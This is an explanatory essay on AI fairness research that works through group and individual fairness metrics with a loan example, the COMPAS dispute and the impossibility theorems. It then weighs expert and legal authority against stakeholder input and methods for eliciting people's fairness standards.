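# Human-centred AI fairness research: why stakeholder input is at an early stage and what would mature it

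## How AI fairness is measured and what human-centred research adds

AI fairness research studies whether decisions that rely on artificial intelligence treat people justly. Banks use AI models to screen loan applicants, employers use them to sort job applications, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The field's standard tool is the fairness metric, a formula that scores how equally people or groups fare under a model's decisions. AI experts, meaning the researchers and practitioners who build AI models or test them for fairness, devised these metrics and usually choose which one to apply.

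Human-centred fairness researchers judge an AI system by the values of the people it affects as well as by experts' measures, and look for ways those people can help decide what fair treatment is. These people are called stakeholders, a term for anyone with an interest in the system: its decision subjects (such as loan applicants), users, builders and regulators. Most decision subjects are lay stakeholders, with no training or work experience in AI. They need no training to feel that a refusal was unfair, but choosing the formula that captures the unfairness is much harder. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023), a study in which lay people gave feedback on a credit-rating model, counts more than 20 fairness metrics and notes that they often conflict.

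### A loan model and its four outcomes

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications. The model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, based on features, which are pieces of information such as the applicant's income, occupation or existing debts. The bank approves everyone above a cut-off. Some features may be protected, meaning the law forbids discrimination based on them. The credit model that Taka and colleagues showed to lay people used 49 features, of which gender, marital status and age were protected.

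Every decision then has one of four outcomes. A true approval is a loan to someone who repays, and a false approval is a loan to someone who does not. A true refusal turns away an applicant who would have defaulted, and a false refusal turns away one who would have repaid. The two errors land on different people. A false refusal may cost the applicant a house or a business. A false approval costs the bank its money, and may leave the borrower with a debt and a ruined credit record. (There is also a practical snag. A bank finds out what its borrowers do, but never what the people it refused would have done, so any count of false refusals rests on past records or on an estimate.)

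Metrics that count these four outcomes measure outcome fairness, which is whether loans and refusals are distributed fairly across people. Taka and colleagues distinguish this from procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made, and from interactional fairness, which concerns whether people are treated with respect during the process. An applicant can accept that the bank was right to refuse her and still object that it considered her marital status. Even if she accepts all the features the bank used, she can resent a form letter that gave no reasons. AI research has mostly measured outcomes, but a model can do well on an outcome metric while using a feature that applicants find outrageous.

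### Metrics for groups

Group fairness metrics compare outcomes or error rates between groups, such as men and women. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), a study in which lay people negotiated over metrics, defines six of them in words. The definitions below apply them to the loan model, where $D=1$ means an approval, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, and $G$ is the applicant's group, $a$ or $b$.

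| Metric | What must be equal in both groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (or statistical parity) | The share of all applicants whom the model approves | $P(D{=}1 \mid G{=}a) = P(D{=}1 \mid G{=}b)$ |
| Equal opportunity | The share approved among those who would repay | $P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}1, G{=}a) = P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}1, G{=}b)$ |
| Predictive equality | The share approved among those who would not repay | $P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}0, G{=}a) = P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}0, G{=}b)$ |
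| Equalized odds | Both of these error-related shares | Equal opportunity and predictive equality together |
| Outcome test (or predictive parity) | The share who would repay among those approved | $P(Y{=}1 \mid D{=}1, G{=}a) = P(Y{=}1 \mid D{=}1, G{=}b)$ |
| Conditional statistical parity | The share approved among applicants with the same legitimate features $L$ | $P(D{=}1 \mid L{=}l, G{=}a) = P(D{=}1 \mid L{=}l, G{=}b)$ for every $l$ |

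Anyone with a list of approvals can check demographic parity, because it depends only on the decisions and not on who would repay. A bank can therefore satisfy it while choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other. Equal opportunity addresses this problem for creditworthy applicants by requiring that they have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Predictive equality sets the same requirement for applicants who would default.

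The outcome test starts with the applicants a bank has approved and compares how often each group repays. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the bank has probably held women to a higher standard.

Conditional statistical parity permits a gap in approvals as long as legitimate features account for it. Luo and colleagues give credit history and employment status as examples of such features in credit rating. Whether a model counts as fair therefore depends on which features are considered legitimate. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in group A have a long credit history but only 40 of 100 in group B do, and that the model approves 65% of applicants with a long history and 20% of those without, in either group. It then approves 56 applicants in A and 38 in B. Someone who considers credit history a proper basis for lending will judge the model fair, while someone who believes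 that group B has short histories because banks used to turn its members away will think that the model perpetuates that injustice.

Group metrics can also miss unfairness when they check only one protected feature at a time. A model can approve men and women at the same rate, and black and white applicants at the same rate, and still refuse black women far more often than anyone else. Subgroup fairness applies the same formulas to combinations of protected features. But the combinations multiply quickly, and some contain too few people to measure a rate, or none at all.

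### Metrics for individuals

Equal averages can also hide an injustice to one person. Individual fairness is the family of metrics that test whether similar people get similar decisions, and consistency is its plainest member. For each applicant, the analyst finds the $k$ most similar applicants and compares the decisions:

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left| D_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} D_j \right|$$

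Here $n$ is the number of applicants and $N_k(i)$ is the set of applicant $i$'s nearest neighbours. Taka and colleagues set $k$ at five. An approved applicant with four approved neighbours and one refused neighbour adds a gap of 0.2 to the sum, and a model scores 1 if every applicant gets the same decision as all five neighbours. Deciding which applicants are similar is harder than the arithmetic, because somebody has to say whether two applicants with equal incomes and different postcodes are alike.

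Counterfactual fairness, which Luo and colleagues also place among the individual metrics, compares each applicant with an imagined version of the same person. It holds if the applicant would get the same decision in a world where he or she belonged to the other group:

$$P(D_{G \leftarrow a}{=}1 \mid X{=}x, G{=}a) = P(D_{G \leftarrow b}{=}1 \mid X{=}x, G{=}a)$$

The arrow stands for setting the group to $a$ or $b$, and $X$ for the applicant's other features. The test requires a theory of what group membership causes, because if a female applicant had been a man, she might also have had a different job, salary and credit record. Changing "female" to "male" on the form and running the model again would miss those differences. People with different theories will reach different conclusions about whether the same model is fair.

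### Thresholds and the 80% rule

No real model treats two groups exactly equally, so a metric needs a fairness threshold, the largest measured difference at which the system still counts as fair. There is no universal standard for setting one. The best-known threshold is 0.8 for the demographic parity ratio, which is the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group. Luo and colleagues say that, "according to US law", a system with a ratio of 0.8 or higher counts as fair enough.

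The "four-fifths rule" comes from 1978 guidelines on hiring and promotion that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), includes in its regulations. Under the rule, federal agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. They may also count a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, or disregard a larger one if it is based on very small numbers. An employer whose test falls short can defend it by showing that it is a valid measure for the job. The rule is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies. It covers race, sex and ethnic group in employment and does not apply to loans.

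The 0.8 threshold may not last much longer either. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. When the Justice Department announced the opinion, it said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that no final rule had yet appeared. Researchers who test a credit model against 0.8 are using a threshold from employment law that the EEOC is trying to drop.

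### One model, several verdicts

Fairness metrics can give conflicting results for the same model. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 30 of 100 in group B. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Its error rates are equal across the groups, but it approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B.

In group A, this gives 56 approvals, of which 48 are true and 8 false. In group B, it gives 38 approvals, of which 24 are true and 14 false. Equalized odds holds exactly, and the model classifies 80 people correctly in each group. Demographic parity fails because 38 divided by 56 is 0.68, well under 0.8. The outcome test also fails because 86% of the approved applicants in A would repay, against 63% in B.

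Three different claims about fairness are true of the same 200 loan decisions. An applicant from group B can complain that her group gets a third fewer loans than group A. An applicant from group A can complain that the bank holds group B to an easier standard, citing the lower repayment rate among B's borrowers. The bank can reply that its error rates are the same in both groups.

Fixing one failure makes another worse. If the bank raises group B to 56 approvals, at least 26 of those loans must go to people who will default, because B has only 30 good payers. If the bank instead wants 86% of B's borrowers to repay, it could keep the 24 true approvals and cut the false ones from 14 to 4, provided it had good enough information to tell them apart. B would then receive half as many loans as A.

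| Version of the model | Approvals in A and B | Ratio | Approved, of those who would repay | Approved, of those who would not | Would repay, of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 56 and 38 | 0.68 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 86% and 63% |
| Equal approvals | 56 and 56 | 1.00 | 80% and 100% | 20% and 37% | 86% and 54% |
| Equal repayment among borrowers | 56 and 28 | 0.50 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 6% | 86% and 86% |

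### The COMPAS dispute

This clash became public in 2016 over Northpointe's COMPAS, a tool for American courts that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS falsely flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

The figures are in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to criminal records, and followed 7,214 defendants for two years, treating any score above "low" as higher risk. Among black defendants with no new arrest, 45% had received a higher-risk score, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of the white defendants low risk, and 28% of the black ones. (A "positive" here is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive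 harms the person, where in the loan example it gives the person a loan.)

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It relied on predictive parity, another name for the outcome test, which requires that black and white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffend at the same rate. ProPublica's own tables nearly meet this standard, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended. ProPublica had based its conclusion on a different measure, the error rates among defendants who reoffended and among those who did not.

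### Why no model can satisfy everyone

Two mathematical results soon showed that the disagreement would not go away with a better tool. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links the quantities on each side of the dispute. It is easy to rebuild for loans. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its applicants who would repay. Let TPR be the share approved among those who would repay, FPR the share approved among those who would not, and PPV the share who would repay among those approved. In a group of $n$ applicants there are $np \times \text{TPR}$ true approvals and $n(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$ false ones. The ratio of false to true approvals must also equal $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Putting the two together gives

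$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If the outcome test holds, PPV is the same in both groups, and if equal opportunity holds, TPR is too. The only term that can still differ is $p/(1-p)$, which is 1.5 for group A and about 0.43 for group B, so the false-approval rate in A must be three and a half times that in B. The last row of the table shows these rates, 20% for A and just under 6% for B. When base rates differ and the model makes some mistakes, equalized odds and the outcome test cannot both hold.

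Chouldechova reports that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Broward County data reoffended. If predictive value and the share of reoffenders missed were equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The ratio ProPublica found was higher, about 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended. The equation guarantees some imbalance in error rates but doesn't determine how it is split between false positives and false negatives.

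Chouldechova also calculated how the imbalance affects penalties. If a high-risk label brings a longer penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups of people who would not reoffend is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, a policy of adding 12 months for a higher-risk score would give black defendants who did not reoffend about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who did not.

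Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a cut-off. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first is calibration, which means that within each group, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay, and likewise for every other score. The second is balance for the positive class, which means that people who would repay get the same average score in both groups. The third is balance for the negative class, which means the same for people who would not repay.

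Let $x$ be the average score of those who would repay and $y$ the average score of those who would not. The balance conditions make $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate $p$, so $p = px + (1-p)y$, or $p(1-x+y) = y$. This must hold for group A, where $p$ is 0.6, and for group B, where $p$ is 0.3. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $0.3(1-x+y) = 0$, so $y$ is 0 and $x$ is 1. Everyone who would repay therefore scores 100% and everyone who would not scores zero, which is perfect prediction.

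The theorem applies to human judges and loan officers as well as software, because it does not depend on how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which all three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. A lender therefore cannot avoid the conflict by relaxing each condition slightly, but the conflict may be too small to matter where two groups repay at almost the same rate.

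Neither paper settles which condition to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The context can narrow the options (she finds demographic parity hard to motivate for predictions of reoffending), but beyond that the choice depends on what people owe one another. In the loan example, those who insist on demographic parity hold that the difference between 60 and 30 comes from past wrongs or poor measurement, and that the bank should not pass it on. Those who insist on the outcome test hold that an approval should represent the same risk whoever receives it. Those who insist on equal opportunity give priority to applicants who would repay, and accept that group B as a whole gets fewer loans. A statistician is best placed to calculate the consequences of each position,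 but that doesn't mean the statistician should decide who bears them.

Once someone has chosen a fairness metric, engineers can build it into the software by relabelling or reweighting the training data, adding a penalty for unfairness while the model learns, or adjusting the model's decisions afterwards. Taka and colleagues point out that such methods usually target one particular metric and a few protected features. They don't control what happens to the other metrics.

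### From statistics to the people affected

Researchers debated numerical tests of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but largely gave up because they could not agree on when one definition was better than another. The COMPAS dispute revived the subject among computer scientists. A conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now known as FAccT, first met in February 2018, in New York. It meets every year and includes lawyers and social scientists as well as statisticians.

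Much of the early practical work on AI fairness served AI experts. IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-If Tool calculate metrics for people who already understand them. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and shape computer systems, instead built interfaces for people with no background in AI. These included parents and social workers, who examined a model for child-maltreatment cases, and loan officers and potential applicants, who examined lending decisions. Some researchers used participatory design, in which the people affected by a system take part in design decisions.

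Researchers had several reasons to seek stakeholders' views on fairness. If choosing a fairness metric is a choice of values, the people who live with the result have a claim to a say in it. Luo and colleagues also warn that a model experts certify as fair may fail in use because stakeholders do not consider it fair. And stakeholders may care about things that the standard metrics leave out, including features that no law protects.

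### What "nascent" refers to

Researchers in this area often describe it as young. Taka and colleagues use the word "nascent" specifically for work on incorporating the feedback of non-expert stakeholders. A survey or an interview only records what people think is fair. To incorporate that feedback, someone has to use it to change the model and then check what the change did.

In the first part of their own study, 58 lay participants could look through a model's decisions on 1,000 loan applications, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and adjust the weight of each feature. The researchers then added the marked cases to the training data in various ways and retrained the model, once with everyone's feedback and once for each participant separately. They measured the results on a range of group and individual fairness metrics. In the second part, 66 participants saw how their feedback affected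 the model's fairness as they gave it. The team's previous attempt had shown an improvement on only one metric, for one feature that was not a protected attribute.

The paper's wording varies. In the introduction, Taka's team describes "seeking and integrating" lay people's input as being in its infancy, which, read strictly, includes asking for input as well as using it. The studies the team reviews make that hard to defend as a claim about asking in general. Some inferred people's preferred metric from how they would decide set cases, others had people choose between two models, and one explained the metrics and let people pick. Luo and colleagues, whose team shares several members with Taka's, refer to "numerous studies" of people's metric preferences.

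Asking stakeholders about fairness still has unsolved problems. Luo and colleagues describe three questions as underexplored: how to convey metrics to people without AI expertise, how to capture each person's preferences, and how a group might agree. But researchers have a choice of methods for asking and a body of results to debate. On incorporating stakeholders' feedback, Taka and colleagues had little to build on beyond their own earlier experiment. They regarded two basic questions as open: how to integrate that feedback into a model, and whether doing so makes the model as a whole any fairer.

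## The case for leaving fairness to experts and the law

Lay feedback might not make a model fairer, and some scholars would not want fairness to depend on that feedback even if it did. The position is that statisticians should measure how a model treats people, and legislatures and courts should decide which differences in treatment are wrong. No single author defends all of this, but parts of it come from economists and lawyers who want discrimination to be easier to prove, from guidance for civil servants, and from a philosopher who opposes wider public participation in AI.

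### What measurement makes possible

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that a model's decisions are much easier to investigate than a person's. A woman who sues a bank for discrimination has to show why it refused her a loan, but the loan officer may lie about the reason or may not know it. Reading a model's code won't reveal what it will do, but an investigator can run the model again with one feature of the application changed and see whether the decision changes, which nobody can do with a loan officer.

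The argument depends on separating two programs that people often confuse. A "trainer" learns from past data and produces a "screener", which scores each new applicant. Whoever builds the trainer has to specify what it should predict, which data it learns from and which features it may use. If women get fewer loans than men, an investigator can examine those choices one at a time. She may find that none of them explains the gap, and that it comes from disadvantages that arose before anyone applied.

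Some results of this analysis are counterintuitive. Suppose teachers write weaker college recommendations for students of one race. Only a model with access to race can detect that these students get better college grades than their letters predicted, and correct for it. A lay panel might well reject race as a feature and so leave the teachers' bias in place. But Kleinberg and colleagues note that discrimination law also often tries to prevent decision-makers from considering race, so experts and the law do not always agree.

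Engineers can also optimise what they can measure. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of pre-trial release in New York, where an algorithm sorted low-risk from high-risk defendants better than the existing process did. If judges followed its recommendations and detained the riskiest people first, the courts could in principle jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Most of the benefit would go to African-American and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine of every ten jail inmates.

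All this requires records, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make developers store every component of a model, including its training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their concern throughout is with the human choices behind models, and they write that "we need safeguards against the biases of the people who built them."

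### Why the law has a claim to decide

The expert side turns to anti-discrimination law, which elected legislatures have already debated and passed, to decide whom to protect, because measurement alone doesn't determine this. In *AI Fairness in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) accept that people disagree, within and between societies, about what fairness means. They still find considerable agreement on the core idea that all people have equal moral status and a right to equal respect before the law. Human rights treaties and equality statutes rest on that idea. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 turns it into a list of nine protected characteristics, including race, sex, disability, age and religion.

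*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that the main legal norms are reasonably clear for algorithms and that the problem is enforcement. It suggests, for example, requiring public bodies to use systems that auditors can inspect.

A right also protects its holder from other people's preferences, including those of a majority. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compares opinions of three kinds of algorithm: one that favours historically marginalised groups, one that favours historically privileged groups, and one that ignores demographics and treats everyone alike. Such a study can measure how many people accept each kind, but a lender that favoured the privileged would still be discriminating even if every participant approved. The researchers describe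 this kind of work as descriptive, and suggest that it can help align the development and regulation of algorithms with what lay people expect. An advocate of expert authority accepts the description and objects only to basing regulation on it.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes broad, direct public participation in governing AI. He argues that legitimacy does not require it, that it duplicates existing institutions, and that it takes a lot of resources. He also thinks it is morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the executive and the administration more democratic. That remedy suits a welfare office better than a private bank, which is accountable to the public only as far as regulators require. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply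 that eight common arguments against democratising AI are misconceptions, but grant that it may have drawbacks.

### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

Perceived fairness, meaning how fair people say a system is, can differ from how the system treats them. A refused loan applicant sees her own refusal and perhaps a letter, but not how often the bank approves people like her or how many of them would have repaid. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that this lack of information undermines the way discrimination law has worked in Europe. People usually bring a claim because something looked wrong, such as a hostile remark or a rule that obviously excluded them. A model gives no such signs, and it may sort people into groups unlike any the law has historically protected. The people it harms may never learn that they have a complaint.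 Statistical analysis can find patterns that individuals can't see from their own cases.

Some people know how a bank treats them and expect nothing better. Someone whose parents and neighbours never got loans may call a refusal fair because it is normal. Philosophers call this tendency to accept what one can get "adaptive preference". A bank could also raise its fairness ratings by writing kinder letters, without changing any of its decisions.

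The evidence gives some support to both sides. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports research in which perceptions of fairness varied with people's education and gender as well as with what the algorithm decided. It also describes a simulated hiring exercise in which researchers varied the fairness of the algorithm that shortlisted candidates. Participants tended to rate the fairer versions as fairer and to trust them more, so perceptions do carry information about the system. However, the researchers had already decided what made a version fairer, so the exercise can't show whether participants would have chosen the same standard.

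The gap between perceived and actual fairness shows that people's approval isn't enough to make a system fair, but it doesn't show that an expert's metric captures actual fairness. Experts therefore need to justify the metric they pick, and their authority depends partly on how good their reasons are.

### How experts choose in practice

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort and colleagues, 2022) reviews published research on methods for reducing bias. *How is fairness measured in practice?* (Putman, Lewis and Rudoler) reviews a decade of papers that assessed the fairness of predictive algorithms on real-world data.

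| | Hort and colleagues | Putman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 2022 | 2015 to March 2025 |
| Papers analysed for metrics | 324 | 312 |
| Different metrics found | 109 | 144 |
| Average number of metrics per paper | 2 | 3.2 |
| Papers using few metrics | 45% used only one | 46% used one or two |

Although many fairness metrics exist, researchers mostly use the same few. Of the 324 papers that Hort and colleagues analysed, 136 measured the difference in approval rates between groups and 91 measured equal opportunity. Only four used consistency, the most popular metric of individual fairness.

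Putman and colleagues also checked what reasons researchers gave. Three quarters of the papers (235) supported their choice of metric only by citing earlier papers that had used it. Fifteen offered evidence that the metric was valid for the setting in question. Only 14 cited a specific law or policy as the basis for their fairness analysis, which counts against the hope that experts will carry out what legislatures have decided. Two papers involved people affected by the algorithm, in both cases people who used it in their work, and none involved people the algorithm made predictions about.

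*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the team behind EARN Fairness, describes similar habits in how experts set up a test. Experts often check a single protected feature, such as gender, and sometimes add race or age. They choose popular metrics that are easy to implement, take them from their organisation's standard set, or reuse those from an earlier evaluation. They tend to apply the same metric to every feature. For the threshold, they usually take the 80% ratio from US employment guidelines or allow a difference of up to 10% between groups. In earlier research, AI experts reported trouble deciding which features to protect and which metrics to apply.

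A good reason for researchers to use the same metric is that readers can compare methods and know the metric's weaknesses. But the wish to compare results also keeps researchers using old datasets. In Hort and colleagues' survey, 77% of the papers used a dataset called Adult, drawn from the 1994 US census, in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Later research found that how fair a model looks on such data depends on the income threshold. Hort and colleagues mention this criticism but still advise newcomers to include Adult so that others can compare their results.

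These surveys cover published papers, so they reveal little about what banks do. Unlike most researchers, banks also have a motive for "fairness washing", a worry that Putman and colleagues describe. A developer does this by calculating many metrics and reporting only the ones on which its model does well.

### What the law leaves open

A law that specified the fairness metric would stop companies from choosing whichever one makes their systems look best, but most laws don't specify one. Wachter and colleagues found that European legislators deliberately wrote non-discrimination law in general terms. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity is too large, which statistics to admit and what might justify the difference. The researchers call this "contextual equality" and consider it a strength, since the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm and on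 the history of the group that suffers it. But a developer has to pick a metric before any judge sees the case, so when the law doesn't specify one, a decision that belonged to the courts passes to the people who write the software.

Their answer is to standardise the evidence and leave the verdict to the judge. They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals, among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect $L$. Group $b$ is at a disadvantage if

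$$P(G{=}b \mid D{=}0, L{=}l) > P(G{=}b \mid D{=}1, L{=}l)$$

The bank in the earlier example approved 65% of applicants with a long credit history and 20% of the rest. Group B received 40% of the approvals and 58% of the refusals, which looks bad for the bank. But group B received a third of both the approvals and the refusals among applicants with a long history, and three quarters of both among those with a short one. The disparity disappears once the comparison accounts for credit history. A judge would decide whether credit history counts as a legitimate feature.

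This is a good answer to cherry-picking, because every bank would have to produce the same statistics. It does less for applicants whose cases never reach a court, and it does not cover groups that no statute mentions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* warns that algorithms allow new kinds of differentiation that could escape current law.

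The 80% rule makes American law look more definite, but Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that the rule only starts a legal argument. Even if a test is job-related, a claimant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. A developer who encodes the 80% figure as "the legal standard" leaves out most of the law. The federal government is also trying to withdraw the guidelines behind the figure, and Congress has no vote on the withdrawal, which weakens the claim that the threshold expresses a democratic decision. That claim is much stronger for the list of protected features, which legislatures enacted.

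### Choosing between metrics that conflict

Statisticians can prove that two metrics conflict, but Selbst and colleagues argue that mathematics cannot determine which to use. They contrast software that screens CVs with software that assesses defendants. Wrongly passing a weak candidate leads to an extra interview for the employer, while wrongly rejecting a strong candidate ends her chance of getting the job. In a criminal court, a false prediction of reoffending may keep someone in jail, so equal false positive rates may matter most. Both judgements are open to dispute because they depend on values.

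The expert side can accept this and still argue that algorithms make trade-offs more explicit. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a selective college where admitting more minority students would lower average first-year grades, because some applicants come from worse schools. An algorithm can quantify that trade-off, and the college then has to say openly what it is willing to give up. Human admissions officers can make the same trade-off without having to state it.

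That improves accountability, but it doesn't settle who should choose. Even official guidance does not give the choice to technical staff. Leslie and colleagues tell project teams to make sure their metric is lawful, consult legal experts where appropriate and involve several disciplines in the choice. Where possible, teams should also ask affected stakeholders whether a trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy for particular groups is acceptable. Expert authority would be most defensible if statisticians calculated the options and a body answerable to the public chose among them. The surveys instead describe individual researchers making the choice, mostly by copying one another.

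### What the models leave out

Selbst and colleagues argue that researchers treat fairness as a property of a model when it belongs to the whole institution around the model. They list five "traps" that follow from this mistake. They accept that abstraction, the practice of hiding detail to make a problem manageable, is basic to computer science, and several of them build fairness methods themselves.

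The framing trap is to test the software and ignore the people who use it. Suppose the loan model approves 80% of the good payers in both groups, but loan officers overrule one in four of its approvals in group B and none in group A. Only 60% of good payers in group B then get loans, but an audit of the software would still show 80% for both groups. Courts have the same problem, because judges follow risk scores in some cases and ignore them in others.

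The portability trap is carrying a definition of fairness from one setting to another. Programmers prize code that works anywhere, but a measure that suits hiring may not suit bail, and one that suits one court may not suit the next. The formalism trap is assuming that a formula can hold the full meaning of fairness. An employer who fires someone breaks the law if the reason is her race but not if the reason is legitimate, although the outcome is the same. People also argue over what fairness means and revise it, and a definition in code locks in one side of the argument.

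New technology can also change the institution that adopts it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Risk scores used at sentencing measure how dangerous someone is, so they may push judges towards locking people up for public safety and away from other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation. Finally, the solutionism trap is starting from the technology without asking whether anyone should build it.

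The expert side's strongest reply is to the framing trap. Analysts can measure the final decisions as well as the model's recommendations, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that, with proper records, an investigator can identify every case in which a human overruled the algorithm. Selbst and colleagues themselves say that researchers can avoid formalism without giving up mathematical definitions. They want researchers to widen the system's boundary to include at least one social element, and to ask whose problem each definition solves. Similarly, de Troya and colleagues (2025) say that abstraction breaks complex problems into manageable parts but can remove the nuance that social problems require.

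Asked whether a model should be built at all, defenders of measurement would say that the alternative is a human decision-maker, who may be worse. This is a reasonable point that researchers could test but seldom do. Putman and colleagues found that only eight of 312 papers compared an algorithm's fairness with that of people doing the same task. They suspect this is partly because such comparisons are expensive and need ethical approval.

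### Three ways the two literatures can relate

Human-centred research can complement this approach by taking the experts' metrics as given and asking people to choose among them. Engineers already have ways to use those choices. For example, Hort and colleagues describe a method that builds a model around a weighted combination of metrics that users select. This keeps the benefits of measurement and hands over only the choice of values. But experts still decide which metrics are available, and none of them addresses an applicant's complaint that the bank gave her no reasons for its decision.

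People can also correct the metrics or add to them. When Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit model, the participants wanted to test features far beyond those the law protects. They matched metrics to particular features, set stricter thresholds than experts usually do, and sometimes preferred to design their own measures. Much of this can still be quantified. For example, one measure in Hort and colleagues' survey scores a model by whether users think its features are fair to use. Under the argument from rights, participants may add features to the protected list but may not remove race from it. The law gives no reason to ignore their input within that limit.

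A more radical response is to reject framing fairness in terms of metrics altogether. A defendant may object to a court predicting her behaviour at all, however equal the error rates. Residents of a poor district may want the bank to reopen its branch rather than balance its loan refusals better. No metric would satisfy these people. Leaving fairness to experts helps them least, because experts' methods start only after someone has decided to build a model. A chance to state their views would not be enough either, since an organisation that has already bought the software can record their objections and keep using it.

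## The case for inferring people's standards from their judgements

Few people could write down their idea of fairness as a formula, but most could look at two loan applicants and say whether the bank should treat them alike. Some computer scientists therefore ask people only to judge cases. An algorithm then infers the standard behind their answers, or trains a model to be consistent with those answers.

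In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) infer people's standards from their judgements so that people without technical training can contribute, and so that they aren't limited to voting on metrics researchers have already devised. Inference makes it easier to contribute, but people are still limited to some extent, because an algorithm can only find the kinds of standard its designers provided for.

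### Choosing between models

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposed metric elicitation, a method in which a person repeatedly chooses between two models based on their errors. The researchers ask for comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they rate things on an absolute scale. Their example is a doctor who has a sense of how bad each kind of misdiagnosis is but has never put numbers on it.

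The same idea works for loans. Suppose a woman puts a weight of $w$ on each false refusal and $1-w$ on each false approval, and prefers whichever model has the lower total:

$$\text{Cost} = w \times \text{false refusals} + (1-w) \times \text{false approvals}$$

She doesn't know her own $w$, but researchers can narrow it down by asking her to choose between pairs of cut-offs for the bank's model. A lower cut-off makes the model more lenient, which reduces false refusals and increases false approvals. Each choice rules out some values of $w$.

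| Question | Stricter version | More lenient version | Her choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 false refusals, 10 false approvals | 10 false refusals, 20 false approvals | More lenient | $w$ is above 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 false refusals, 20 false approvals | 6 false refusals, 32 false approvals | Stricter | $w$ is below 0.75 |
| 3 | 10 false refusals, 20 false approvals | 7 false refusals, 25 false approvals | More lenient | $w$ is above 0.625 |

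In question 2, the lenient version avoids 4 false refusals but adds 12 false approvals. It is the better choice only for someone who thinks a false refusal is at least three times as bad as a false approval, which means a $w$ of at least 0.75. After three answers, $w$ must lie between 0.625 and 0.75, so she considers a false refusal between 1.7 and 3 times as bad.

An engineer can turn the result directly into a cut-off. If an applicant will repay with probability $p$, the expected loss is $pw$ from refusing her and $(1-p)(1-w)$ from approving her. Approval is therefore better when $p$ is at least $1-w$. If $w$ is 0.7, the bank should lend to anyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying.

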